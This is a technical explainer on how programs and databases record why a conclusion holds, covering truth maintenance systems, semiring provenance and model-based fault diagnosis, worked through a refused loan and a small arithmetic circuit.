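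The module keeps the justifications of nodes that are out. If register A's entry turns out to be right after all, the module can restore the refusal without repeating the arithmetic. When the refusal is out, the lender does not automatically approve the loan. It still needs a figure for the payments, and it can calculate the ratio of 25% only after the clerk enters 500. The module also cannot recall a letter that the lender has already sent, so somebody has to notice that a conclusion has changed and deal with what people did because of the old one.

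### Finding the assumptions behind a contradiction

In the loan example, the applicant told the lender which entries to doubt. Sometimes a program instead detects a conflict among its own beliefs and has to identify the assumptions responsible. Doyle used the stored justifications to do this, in a method called dependency-directed backtracking. The module traces the contradiction back to the assumptions that produced it, withdraws one of them, and records the full set, called a "nogood", so that the program never tries that combination again.

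De Kleer demonstrates the advantage with a small problem. A program has to choose 0 or 1 for each of *x*, *y* and *z* so that *y* differs from both *x* and *z*. Before comparing two values, it must calculate the factorial of a number around 100,000 for each of them, a step included so that mistakes waste a lot of computing time. There are eight combinations, so a program that tries them all from scratch performs 24 of these calculations.

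A common improvement is to go back to the most recent choice whenever something fails, which reduces the number of calculations to 14. But once the program has chosen *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, it has already failed, and changing *z* is wasted effort. The dependency records show that the conflict comes from *x* and *y* alone, so the program can go straight back to *y*, and it keeps its earlier results. De Kleer counts eight of the 14 calculations as easily avoidable, which leaves six, one for each value of each variable.

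*The Art of the Propagator* (Radul and Sussman, 2009) reports a similar saving on a puzzle in which five tenants live on five floors and six clues restrict who can live where. There are 3,125 ways to assign floors to tenants. A simple search examined 582 of them before finding the answer, while the paper's program ran into 63 dead ends. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because tracing a dead end to its causes also takes work, but the records clearly narrowed the search.

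The method identifies a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, but not which of them is false. Radul and Sussman's program drops the first guess in the set. That is acceptable in a puzzle, where the program can try again, but choosing between a faulty register and a faulty rule takes further evidence. The method also needs a contradiction to start from. Registers A and B agreed on 700, so the lender's program would have found no contradiction. If register B had correctly listed 500, the program could have reported that *a* and *b* conflict before it refused anyone.

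### Labelling conclusions with their assumptions

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer, who worked at Xerox, found this a poor fit for programs that diagnose electronic circuits, because they have to compare explanations that contradict one another. If assumptions A and B conflict, Doyle's system lets the program work with only one of them at a time. De Kleer objected that a conflict rules out only the conclusions that depend on both, and that a program may have good reasons to explore each separately. Doyle's system also makes it awkward to give up an assumption temporarily and return to it later.

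In de Kleer's assumption-based version, every conclusion has a label that lists each minimal set of assumptions sufficient to support it. A set is minimal if it would no longer support the conclusion with any member removed. If the lender treats its data as assumptions and takes its rule for granted, the refusal's label consists of {*i*, *a*} and {*i*, *b*}. The program can then find out whether the refusal still holds without *a* by checking whether any set in the label leaves *a* out, without withdrawing anything or following any links.

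The program calculates a conclusion's label by combining the labels of the statements that led to it. In de Kleer's worked example, the assumptions are A to E, and the program has already recorded that A, B and E contradict one another. The statement *x* + *y* = 1 holds under either {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and *x* = 1 holds under either {A, C} or {D, E}. Together these statements imply that *y* = 0, so the program merges each set in one label with each set in the other.

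| Set for *x* + *y* = 1 | Set for *x* = 1 | Merged set | Kept in the label of *y* = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, C | A, B, C | Yes |
| A, B | D, E | A, B, D, E | No, because A, B and E conflict |
| B, C, D | A, C | A, B, C, D | No, because A, B and C are enough |
| B, C, D | D, E | B, C, D, E | Yes |

The difficulty is the number of possible sets of assumptions. A program can make or not make each assumption, so each one doubles the number of sets, and *n* assumptions give 2ⁿ. Five assumptions give 32 sets, 20 give about a million, and 1,000 give a number with 302 digits.

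De Kleer nevertheless considered his system practical with 1,000 assumptions, because it never has to list most of the sets. If {A, B, C} supports a conclusion, so does every larger consistent set that contains it, so the label needs only the smallest such sets. Similarly, once the program has recorded that two assumptions conflict, it can ignore every set that contains both, which is a quarter of all the sets. De Kleer argued that it is hard to construct a problem that forces the system to consider every combination, unless the problem has exponentially many solutions or takes exponential work to set up.

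Some ordinary-looking problems, however, have very many solutions. Suppose the lender adds up 20 debts, and each debt has its own entry in each of the two registers. Either entry is enough to support the figure for that debt, so the 40 entries give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal sets that support the total. Doyle's system would store 40 justifications for the debts and one for the sum, and would do some work whenever a clerk disputed an entry. De Kleer's would have done that work in advance for about a million situations, most of which would never arise.

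The choice between them therefore depends on how often somebody needs to ask "what if?". De Kleer wrote that conventional systems suit tasks where one solution is enough, and that his system suits tasks that require all the solutions. An investigator comparing several theories of what went wrong has more use for every combination of assumptions than a lender that handles one dispute at a time, which has little.

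De Kleer's system is also poor at deleting justifications. If a deleted justification had helped to establish a contradiction, the program may have to reinstate sets that it had ruled out and recalculate many labels. He recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification that someone might later want to withdraw, then withdrawing the justification by declaring that assumption contradictory. This works well, but the designer has to anticipate which rules people might doubt. If the lender never made *r* an assumption, the labels cannot show what would happen without *r*.

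Both kinds of system proved harder to use than their theory suggested. *(A)TMS in Expert Systems* (Paulokat, 1992), a collection of workshop abstracts, describes great potential in theory and many problems in connecting the modules to working programs. One cause is that the module records only the inferences that the main program reports. De Kleer traces several difficulties to programs that decide what to do next without informing the module. Unreported inferences can make a program inefficient, but the more serious problem for somebody investigating an error is that the record looks complete when it isn't.

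### Measuring a building with a barometer

The propagators that Sussman recommended build this bookkeeping into ordinary calculation. In Radul and Sussman's design, a program consists of cells, which hold information, and propagators, which read some cells and add information to others. A cell can combine partial information about the same quantity from several sources, and it records which premises the result depends on.

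One example comes from an old physics joke about measuring the height of a building with a barometer. One method is to compare their shadows. The barometer is between 0.3 and 0.32 metres tall and casts a shadow of 0.36 to 0.37 metres, while the building's shadow is 54.9 to 55.1 metres long. Both have the same ratio of height to shadow length, so the building is at least 54.9 × 0.3 / 0.37 = 44.514 metres tall and at most 55.1 × 0.32 / 0.36 = 48.978 metres tall.

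Another method is to drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, which takes between 2.9 and 3.1 seconds. The distance fallen is half the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by the square of the time, which gives a height between 41.163 and 47.243 metres. The cell for the building's height keeps the overlap between this range and the one from the shadows, 44.514 to 47.243 metres. The lower limit comes from the shadows and the upper limit from the fall, so the cell lists both as support.

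When Radul and Sussman enter a less precise fall time, 2.9 to 3.3 seconds, the resulting height range is so wide that it adds nothing to the estimate from the shadows, and the cell continues to list only the shadows. The record therefore leaves out data that the program used but that did not affect the result.

Next, the building's superintendent accepts a barometer as a gift and in return gives the height as exactly 45 metres. This agrees with both measurements and is more precise, so the answer becomes 45 metres, supported only by the superintendent's statement. Finally, somebody calculates the height from the difference in air pressure between the ground and the roof and gets 46 to 50 metres, which conflicts with the superintendent's figure. The program reports a contradiction and lists the superintendent's statement and the pressure reading as its source. It does not list the shadows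 or the fall time, because they are compatible with either height.

The user can then choose which sources to believe, and the program gives the best answer that they support.

| Sources the user believes | Height in metres | Sources supporting the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 44.514 to 48.978 | Shadows |
| Fall time | 41.163 to 47.243 | Fall time |
| Shadows and fall time | 44.514 to 47.243 | Shadows and fall time |
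| Shadows, fall time and superintendent | 45 | Superintendent |
| All four | Contradiction | Superintendent and pressure |
| All except the superintendent | 46 to 47.243 | Fall time and pressure |

Dropping the superintendent's figure for the building's height changes other conclusions too, because the program reasons in both directions. Given the exact height of the building, it can work backwards through the shadows and narrow the barometer's height to between 0.3 and 0.30328 metres. Without the superintendent's figure but with the pressure reading, that range becomes 0.30054 to 0.31839 metres. The user can restore the figure later, and the program will still have its earlier results.

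A premise can also stand for a method. Radul and Sussman's *Revised Report on the Propagator Model* suggests giving a program several ways of solving the same problem, so that if one works badly, users can identify it by its premises and ignore it. For the loan, this would mean marking everything that depends on rule *r* and then asking what the lender would have decided without that rule.

### A measurement that should not be on the list

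The program itself makes a mistake when it lists its sources for the height of the barometer. Using every source except the pressure reading, it gives a range of 0.3 to 0.30328 metres and lists three sources: the superintendent, the shadows and the fall time. The fall time is irrelevant, because the range stays the same if the user stops believing that source.

The mistake arises because the cell combines information one piece at a time. It starts with the shadow experiment's direct measurement, 0.3 to 0.32. The fall time and the shadows together lower the upper limit to 0.31839, so the cell now lists both as support for the whole range. The superintendent's figure and the shadows then give a range of 0.29401 to 0.30328. The cell takes its new upper limit from this range and keeps 0.3 as its lower limit. The fall time contributed only the old upper limit, which the superintendent's figure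 has replaced. It stays on the list because the cell recorded it as support for the whole range, including the 0.3.

Somebody looking for an error in the barometer's height might therefore check the stopwatch for no reason. Similarly, a lender's records might list a credit register that had no effect on a refusal, and the applicant might waste weeks disputing its entry. Radul and Sussman's program corrects the list and saves the correction once the user tries leaving out the fall time, but the user has to think of doing so. They note that storing separate reasons for the upper and lower limits would have prevented the mistake.

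Their simplest version, in which a cell keeps only one value and one set of premises, can also leave out a source that matters. When a second source confirms a value already in the cell, the cell normally keeps the original premises and discards the new ones. If the lender used this version and read register A first, "payments are 700" would list *a* but not *b*. A clerk who learned that *a* was wrong would expect the refusal to be withdrawn, even though register B still supported it. The version with a truth maintenance system in each cell avoids this by storing both sets of premises.

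### What the record costs

The simplest version is appealing because it is small. Radul and Sussman claim that a program can store the set of premises behind each value while using at most a fixed multiple of the memory it would otherwise need, however long the calculation runs. Storing how the program derived each value is, in their words, "intrinsically a bit more expensive", but it makes better explanations possible.

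The claim about premises holds only if the number of premises stays limited. De Kleer used a compact way to store a set, reserving one bit for each possible member. With 1,000 premises, each value needs 125 bytes for its set, in addition to the 8 bytes that a number typically takes up. This makes the total storage about 17 times what the numbers alone would need. The multiple is fixed for a given number of premises, but it rises as the program takes in more data.

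A full derivation, by contrast, grows with the length of the calculation, even if the premises never change. To show that the lender divided 700 by 2,000 and compared the result with 30%, the program must keep the intermediate values and a link for each step, including steps whose results it would otherwise have discarded. The loan needs only four justifications, but storing them soon becomes a problem for a program that performs billions of steps.

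A record of the premises alone is often enough to withdraw a conclusion, provided that it includes the alternative sets of premises. It is less useful for finding a faulty rule. If the lender's program had mistakenly divided income by payments instead of payments by income, the record would still list the same premises, *i* and *a*, and the error would appear only in the derivation.

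## How does a database track where an entry came from?

A truth maintenance system records only the inferences that the main program reports to it. Relational databases, which hold data in tables, largely avoid this weakness. Programs combine the tables by running queries built from a few basic operations, so the database software can work out which stored rows led to each row of a result.

Suppose the lender keeps the data behind the refused loan in three tables, with four relevant rows.

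| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| *i* | Incomes | Applicant 17, income 2,000 |
| *a* | Debts | Applicant 17, register A, payments 700 |
| *b* | Debts | Applicant 17, register B, payments 700 |
| *r* | Limits | Payments may be at most 30% of income |

The lender's query combines each income with the payments listed for the same applicant and with the limit. It keeps the combinations in which the payments exceed the limit, and returns the applicant's number, income and payments with the word "refused". Two combinations meet this condition, one containing *a* and the other *b*. They produce identical rows, which the query merges into a single row (applicant 17, 2,000, 700, refused).

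### Where, why and how

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes between the source data that influenced whether a result exists and the places in the source that its values came from. The second, called where-provenance, is the cell or cells from which the query copied a value.

| Value in the result | Where-provenance |
|---|---|
| 17 | Applicant cell of *i* |
| 2,000 | Income cell of *i* |
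| 700 | Payments cells of *a* and *b* |
| refused | None, because the query itself supplied the word |

The applicant's number also appears in *a* and *b*. A query that took it from Debts instead of Incomes would have returned the same result, but with different where-provenance. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2007) describes a system called DBNotes that can allow for this by collecting the source cells from every equivalent way of writing a query.

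A calculated figure has no where-provenance, since the query did not copy it from any cell. A reader can therefore use missing where-provenance to tell that a figure was not copied from the data. For example, the averaged earnings in Robodebt would have had no source cell.

Why-provenance consists of sets of source rows, each set sufficient to produce the result. Lineage, an older kind of record, is a single list of all the rows that contributed.

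| Record | Contents for the refusal |
|---|---|
| Lineage | *i*, *a*, *b*, *r* |
| Why-provenance | {*i*, *a*, *r*} and {*i*, *b*, *r*} |

Only the why-provenance shows that the refusal would survive the loss of *a*.

Cheney and colleagues call a sufficient set a witness. The set of all four rows is also a witness, and so is any witness with unrelated rows added to it. If the database held 20 other rows, the refusal would have 3 × 2²⁰, or 3,145,728, witnesses. Buneman and colleagues therefore keep a much smaller collection, which the software can calculate from the query. That collection can change if someone rewrites the query in an equivalent form, but the minimal witnesses within it stay the same. De Kleer's system stored these minimal witnesses as a label, except that the label for the refusal left out *r* because the lender took its rule for granted.

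How-provenance also records how the query combined the rows. Suppose the lender decides to refuse a loan only if two register entries agree. The programmer who writes the new query pairs the Debts table with itself but forgets to require that the two entries come from different registers. In the table below, multiplication means the query used rows together, and addition means either alternative is enough.

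| Query | How-provenance of the refusal |
|---|---|
| One entry is enough | *i*·(*a* + *b*)·*r* |
| Two must agree, with the mistake | *i*·(*a*² + 2*ab* + *b*²)·*r* |
| Two must agree, corrected | *i*·2*ab*·*r* |

The term *a*² shows that the query checked register A's entry against itself. Why-provenance would have shown that *a* was sufficient without *b*, but not that the query had used *a* twice.

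### One expression, several uses

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced how-provenance. Other researchers had already devised separate calculations for databases with missing data, databases with probabilities, tables with repeated rows, and lineage. Green and colleagues noticed that all four followed the same pattern and turned it into a general method.

Each stored row gets its own symbol. When a query joins rows, the software multiplies their symbols, and if several combinations produce the same result, it adds the products. The two combinations behind the refusal are *i*·*a*·*r* and *i*·*b*·*r*, which add up to *i*·(*a* + *b*)·*r*. An absent row has the value 0.

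The two operations can be any pair that forms a commutative semiring. In a commutative semiring, the order and grouping of terms make no difference in either operation, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Subtraction is not required. Green and colleagues showed that a set of standard equivalences between queries holds exactly when the operations obey these laws. Database software relies on such equivalences when it rearranges a query to run faster, so most rearrangements leave the expression unchanged. One exception is adding or removing a redundant join of a table with itself.

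The lender can store the expression once and evaluate it in different ways.

| Question | Values | "Used together" becomes | "Either suffices" becomes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the refusal stand without *a*? | *a* = 0, the others 1 | and | or | 1 and (0 or 1) and 1 = 1, so yes |
| How many derivations does it have? | All 1 | × | + | 1 × (1 + 1) × 1 = 2 |
| What is the least time needed to check it? | *i* = 5, *a* = 20, *b* = 3, *r* = 0 minutes | + | the smaller of the two | 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 minutes |

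An auditor can check one complete derivation, the one that uses register B, in eight minutes. Here the check would fail because *b* is wrong, and the auditor would need another 20 minutes to check *a* before concluding that nothing supports the refusal. The expression cannot show which rows are wrong, but it can help rank the suspect rows.

Green and colleagues proved that evaluating the stored expression gives the same answer as attaching the values to the source rows first and then running the query. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) lists further uses. For confidence scores, the software multiplies the scores of rows used together and keeps the highest score among alternatives. For access control, rows used together take the strictest of their security levels, and alternatives take the least strict. If *a* were secret, *b* confidential and the other rows public,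 anyone cleared for confidential data could see the refusal, because *b* is enough to produce it.

### Where the algebra fails

The method works well for queries in which an extra source row can never remove a result. In a query with negation, an extra row can remove one. Suppose the lender's query ignores *a* if the Disputes table has an entry against it. The refusal may then depend on the absence of a row, which no product of existing rows can express. Doyle's system handled this case with an out-list.

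One remedy is to add a limited kind of subtraction called monus. For counts, it works like ordinary subtraction but stops at zero, so 2 minus 3 is 0. However, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) proved in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* that no definition of subtraction preserves all the expected equivalences in every semiring. One of these equivalences is *x*·(*y* − *z*) = *x*·*y* − *x*·*z*, which means a query can join tables before or after it subtracts and get the same result.

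Security levels violate this law. Subtracting *z* from *y* leaves *y* if *y* is less strict than *z*, and otherwise removes the row. Let *x* and *z* be top secret and *y* secret. On the left, *y* − *z* is secret, and joining it with *x* makes it top secret. On the right, both products are top secret, so the subtraction removes the row. One form of the query therefore returns a row and the other returns nothing, although the two should be equivalent.

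The problem is wider than the 2011 paper suggested. In *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026) used a proof-checking program to examine 12 common kinds of annotation. They found that the law also fails for why-provenance and Green's polynomials, contrary to earlier claims.

*Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (2017) avoids subtraction by giving each fact two symbols, one for the fact and one for its negation. If *n* stands for "nobody disputes *a*", the expression for the refusal becomes *i*·(*a*·*n* + *b*)·*r*. When a clerk records a dispute, *n* becomes 0 and the expression reduces to *i*·*b*·*r*, the same result as the out-list gave.

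Aggregation, such as summing or averaging, causes a different problem. Suppose a register lists the applicant's monthly debt payments separately, as 400, 200 and 100, and the lender adds them up. The total depends on which rows are present, and three rows allow seven different totals. With 20 debts, there could be more than a million totals, too many to store each with its own annotation.

In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) instead attach a symbol to each number in the total. If *x*, *y* and *z* stand for the three debts, the lender would store *x*⊗400 + *y*⊗200 + *z*⊗100, where ⊗ links each debt's symbol to its amount. If the debt of 200 turns out to be false, setting *y* to 0 gives the correct total of 500. The same method would have removed the three duplicate deliveries from Horizon's total at Dalmellington.

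The lender still has to compare the total with the limit of 600. The answer depends on which rows are present, so Amsterdamer and colleagues leave the comparison as a symbol until somebody supplies values for the rows. In their 2026 paper, Sen and colleagues resolve the comparison by testing it on every non-empty set of rows that might be present and adding up the annotations of the sets that pass.

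Of the seven sets of debts, only the full one exceeds 600, so the refusal depends on all three debts, written *x*·*y*·*z*. The applicant could overturn it by disproving even the debt of 100, since the other two total exactly 600, which is within the limit. She would be unlikely to guess this from a letter that gave only the total.

The number of sets doubles with each additional row. Sen and colleagues found faster methods for some conditions, such as certain tests on counts, minimums and maximums. But they also proved that, for some queries, deciding whether any set of rows could satisfy the condition is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

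### The loan refusal in W3C PROV

A semiring expression records what happened inside the queries, but not who supplied a row, when the assessment took place or who was responsible for it. The W3C designed its PROV model to record such information in terms of entities, activities and agents. The table shows the refusal in slightly simplified PROV notation.

| PROV statement | Meaning for the loan |
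|---|---|
| `entity(refusal)` | The refusal is a thing with a history, as are *i*, *a*, *b* and *r* |
| `activity(assessment)` | The lender's assessment took place, and the record can include its start and end times |
| `agent(lender)` | The lender can bear responsibility, as can the operators of registers A and B |
| `used(assessment, a)` | The assessment used register A's entry, and similar statements cover *i* and *b* |
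| `wasGeneratedBy(refusal, assessment)` | The assessment produced the refusal |
| `wasDerivedFrom(refusal, a)` | The refusal derives from register A's entry, and likewise from *i* and *b* |
| `wasAttributedTo(a, registerA)` | Register A's operator is responsible for the entry, as register B's is for *b* |
| `wasAssociatedWith(assessment, lender, r)` | The lender was responsible for the assessment, and its plan was to apply *r* |

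The refusal needs *i* and only one of *a* and *b*, but the statements about all three have the same form, so they don't show that *a* and *b* are alternatives. Tannen considers it essential to track alternatives as well as joint use, and compares a record of joint use alone to a log. The lender could record the alternatives by adding the semiring expression to the refusal as an extra attribute, which PROV allows. Some database tools already connect the two approaches. GProM, for example, can export the provenance of its queries in a PROV format, according to *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025).

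### When the data come from another organisation

The lender's record begins with *a* and *b*, but the error occurred earlier. Singh and colleagues proposed decision provenance, a record of the data's path through every organisation involved, from the original inputs to the effects of the decision. For the loan, such a record might start with the bank that reported the debt, continue through the registers to the lender, and extend to anyone who later learned of the refusal.

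Suppose both registers copied the figure of 700 from the same bank report, *c*. Replacing *a* and *b*, which look like independent sources in the lender's expression, with *c* gives *i*·(*c* + *c*)·*r*, or 2*icr*. The refusal still has two derivations, but both disappear if the bank withdraws its report. The lender believed a second source had confirmed the payments, but both registers had copied the same mistake.

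Records usually stop at these boundaries because organisations send each other values without the history attached. Singh and colleagues point out that this can happen between two pieces of software as well as between organisations or jurisdictions, and that there are few technical ways to track data on such a scale. Even with the right software, the lender and the registers would have to agree on how to identify a row. A register might also not want to reveal which bank had reported a debt.

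Some of these obstacles can be removed. Orchestra, a research system for groups that share data, passed provenance between their databases so that each group could reject updates from sources it did not trust, but every participant had to use compatible software. Singh and colleagues suggest that organisations could require provenance in their contracts. This seems more realistic than relying on goodwill, because a register would pay to keep a detailed history while the lender and the applicant would get most of the benefit.

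The record can also show where an entry went. If register A kept a list of everyone who had received its entry, it could notify them all when it corrected the figure to 500. The lender could then look for decisions that depended on *a*. Singh and colleagues also say that software could act on provenance automatically, for example by refusing data that have expired or have passed through an unreliable organisation. Their paper sets out a concept and the research needed to put it into practice, so it does not show that a chain of competing companies would maintain such a record.

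### Recording provenance at the time or reconstructing it later

Database software can record provenance while a query runs or reconstruct it when somebody asks. Cheney and colleagues call these the eager and lazy approaches.

ProvSQL, an extension to the PostgreSQL database system, tracks provenance eagerly. It rewrites each query so that every row of the result comes with a provenance expression. It stores these expressions as a circuit, a graph in which different results can share a common part such as (*a* + *b*). Sen, Maniu and Senellart found that queries took around two to three times as long overall with tracking as without it.

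A lazy system stores nothing extra. When somebody asks about a result, it uses the result, the query and the source data to work out where the result came from. An organisation can add it to an existing database without changing how queries run, and it does no extra work for results that nobody questions. It fails if the organisation has overwritten the source data.

*Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (Lin, 2024) combines the two approaches. The method turns a description of the result into search conditions for the source tables. For "applicant 17, payments 700, refused", it would search Debts for applicant 17 with payments of 700 and find *a* and *b*.

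If the result contained only "applicant 17, refused", the search might also return a third register's entry of 500, which did not affect the refusal. Lin's method can avoid such errors by saving some intermediate results while the query runs. When it can't save them, it may return too many rows. Lin reports that the method traces results in seconds, up to ten times faster than earlier lazy methods.

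A lender could make a sensible compromise by keeping every version of the source rows and the query, then reconstructing the provenance of a refusal only if the applicant complains. Most applicants never will, so the lender would avoid calculating provenance that nobody reads.

The software needed to read the record also has to last. Sen, Maniu and Senellart report that nobody can compile Orchestra any more, because some components it depends on were on servers that have disappeared. Perm, another provenance system, is an unmaintained modification of an obsolete version of PostgreSQL. A lender that may have to explain a refusal years later should therefore store its provenance in a documented format that other programs can read.

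## How is an error traced to a bad input or a faulty component?

The records described so far list what contributed to a result. When the result is wrong, most of the listed items are usually correct. The refused loan depended on four database rows, a division and a comparison, and only the two register entries, *a* and *b*, were wrong. Someone looking for the error has to work out which items could have caused it, then decide which to check first.

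Following the links backwards can return too many inputs or too few. *Explaining Outputs in Modern Data Analytics* (Chothia, Liagouris and colleagues, 2016) describes a case of each. In the first, a program labels the points in a network so that two points have the same label if some path connects them. A direct link from A to B is enough to explain their shared label. But the program recalculates B's label from all its neighbours in every round, so a backward trace takes in the neighbours, then their neighbours, and eventually everything connected to B.

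In the second case, a program counts the words in each document that appear in no other document. One document reads "the quick brown fox" and another reads "the lazy dog". The count for the first is three, because "the" appears in both, and a backward trace from that count leads only to the first document. But running the program on that document alone gives a count of four. The second document affected the result by ruling out "the", so a list of the inputs that contributed words to the count omits it.

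Chothia and colleagues' system traces each value only to its first appearance and adds any other inputs needed to reproduce the result. In tests that included a Twitter network with 1.4 billion links, it produced explanations in tens of milliseconds. But a set of inputs that reproduces a wrong result usually includes many correct inputs.

### Conflict sets and diagnoses

In the 1980s, researchers worked out a general way to narrow the list of possible causes for electronic circuits, where an engineer can measure a wrong output but usually cannot see which part is broken. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, and Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, arrived at the same method independently. Both papers demonstrate it on a small circuit with three multipliers and two adders, whose five inputs are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3.

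| Component | Calculation | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 × 2 | X = 6 |
| M2 | 2 × 3 | Y = 6 |
| M3 | 2 × 3 | Z = 6 |
| A1 | X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | Y + Z | 12 |

The engineer measures 10 at A1's output, which is wrong, and 12 at A2's, which is right. Nobody has yet measured the values X, Y and Z inside the circuit.

The engineer first looks for conflict sets, which are sets of components that cannot all be working, given the measurements. If M1, M2 and A1 were all working, A1 would output 12. It outputs 10, so at least one of them is faulty, and {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict set.

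The correct output provides another conflict set. Suppose that M3 and A2 are working. Then Z is 6, and since A2 outputs 12, Y must also be 6. If M1 were working too, X would be 6, and a working A1 would output 12. It doesn't, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict set. M2 is not in the set because the engineer inferred Y from A2's output without relying on M2.

A diagnosis is a set of faulty components that would account for the measurements. It must include at least one member of every conflict set, since otherwise the engineer would still be assuming that a whole conflict set works. Reiter keeps only the minimal diagnoses, those that would no longer be enough with any member removed. There are four:

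- {M1}, because M1 is in both conflict sets.
- {A1}, for the same reason.
- {M2, M3}. M2 is only in the first conflict set, so the diagnosis needs a member of the second as well.
- {M2, A2}, where A2 is the member of the second set.

M2 cannot be the only faulty component. For A1 to output 10, M2 would have to output 4, and A2 would then output 10 as well. But A2 outputs 12, so if M2 is faulty, a second fault must be cancelling its effect on A2. Either M3 outputs 8 instead of 6, or A2 adds 2 too many.

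Each of the five components may or may not be faulty, which gives 32 combinations. The measurements rule out only five: no faults, M2 alone, M3 alone, A2 alone, and M3 with A2. Each of the remaining 27 contains at least one of the four minimal diagnoses, so a program needs to store only those four. De Kleer and Williams kept the records in de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, treating "this component works" as an assumption. The system records a conflict set as a nogood, a set of assumptions that cannot all be true.

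The method requires a description of how each component should behave, but no list of the ways it can fail. This is useful for software, whose faults are hard to list in advance. But the method can require a lot of computation, because the number of minimal diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of components. De Kleer and Williams found that one, two or three faults usually explain the symptoms, so the work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of possible faults. Reiter's procedure finds the smallest diagnoses first, so the user can stop before reaching improbable combinations. Other researchers later showed that the procedure could miss some diagnoses, and published a correction.

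### Choosing the next measurement

All four diagnoses fit the two outputs, so the engineer has to measure something inside the circuit. The best measurement to take depends on what each diagnosis predicts.

| Diagnosis | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 faulty | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| A1 faulty | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| M2 and M3 faulty | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| M2 and A2 faulty | 6 | 4 | 6 |

If faults are rare, a single fault is much more likely than two at once, so the engineer mainly needs to distinguish M1 from A1, and only measuring X does this. A reading of 4 would show that M1 is faulty, and a reading of 6 would leave A1 as the only single fault that fits.

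De Kleer and Williams turned this reasoning into a calculation by giving each component a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Before any output is measured, the chance that the whole circuit works is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. After the two readings, M1 and A1 each have a 47.8% chance of being the only faulty component, and the other 25 possible combinations of faults share the remaining 4.4%.

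Their program then picks the measurement with the lowest expected entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that would remain. The entropy is *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over all candidates, where *p* is the probability of each. With two equally likely candidates and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1, so one yes-or-no question would identify the right candidate. Once a single candidate is certain, the entropy is 0. Measuring X would bring it most of the way from 1 to 0. Measuring Y would barely help, because Y should be 6 under both leading candidates. On the program's scale, where 1 means a measurement provides no information and 0 is ideal, X scores 0.28, Y 0.94 and Z 0.97.

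The same calculation gives sensible results for a chain of steps. In another of the paper's examples, four inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, are connected in a row. If the final output is wrong, the best place to measure is the middle, because that halves the number of possible faults. But if the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, the best place is right after it. Similarly, someone checking a long calculation might start with the step that has failed most often.

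A high probability can still point to the wrong component. De Kleer and Williams tested their program on a circuit with two faults, in which M2 produced 4 and A2's sum was 2 too high. After the reading X = 6, the program gave a 94.2% probability that adder A1 alone was faulty, although it was working. They suggest stopping once a candidate passes a threshold such as 90%, or a higher one if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. An engineer who stopped at 90% would have replaced a working adder, and the output would still have been 10. When the program continued, the reading Y = 4 proved that M2 was faulty, and Z = 6 raised the probability that M2 and A2 were both faulty to 97%.

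A measurement can also rule out every diagnosis. All four predict that Y is 4 or 6, but Reiter also considers a reading of 5. Four larger diagnoses would then replace them, each with three faulty components: M2, either M1 or A1, and either M3 or A2.

### Diagnosing the loan

The same method works for the loan if the lender treats its data, its division and its rule *r* as components. Suppose the lender knows only that it should have granted the loan. The refusal followed from the income record *i*, the division, the rule and either register entry, *a* or *b*, so the two conflict sets are {*i*, *a*, division, *r*} and {*i*, *b*, division, *r*}. The minimal diagnoses are {*i*}, {division}, {*r*} and {*a*, *b*}.

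The last of these is correct, but the calculation would rank it least likely. If each item has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, two wrong register entries are about a hundred times less likely than one wrong income record. The lender would check the applicant's income, the arithmetic and the rule before considering that both registers might be wrong.

However, the registers may not be independent. If both copied their figure from the same bank report, *c*, the diagnosis {*a*, *b*} becomes {*c*}, which is as likely as any of the other single faults. De Kleer and Williams acknowledge that their method would need much more data to handle dependent faults. For a lender, a record of where the registers got their figures would supply some of that data.

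Another assumption is that a component always gives the same output for the same inputs, which rules out intermittent faults. A communications failure like the one that cancelled a payment at Lepton may not happen again when an engineer repeats the transaction, so an investigator depends on data stored at the time of the failure.

### Responsibility scores for inputs

A database result can depend on more rows than a user could easily check. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a user who looks up the genres of films directed by Tim Burton. The answer includes Music and Musical, which is surprising because Burton is known for dark fantasy. The provenance of these two genres contains 137 rows.

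Meliou and colleagues rank such rows by a score called responsibility, which they adapted from earlier work on causality by Chockler, Halpern and Pearl. A row is decisive if removing it alone would remove the result. Some rows become decisive only after other rows are removed. A row's responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other rows that must be removed to make it decisive. A row that could never become decisive scores 0.

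| Row | What must go first | *k* | Responsibility for the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i* | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| *r* | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| *a* | *b* | 1 | 1/2 |
| *b* | *a* | 1 | 1/2 |
| The applicant's postcode | No removal would make it decisive | – | 0 |

A row's responsibility score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that includes it. Row *i* is a diagnosis on its own, so it scores 1, while *a* needs *b* to form a minimal diagnosis, so it scores 1/2. In the circuit, M1 and A1 would score 1, and the other three components 1/2.

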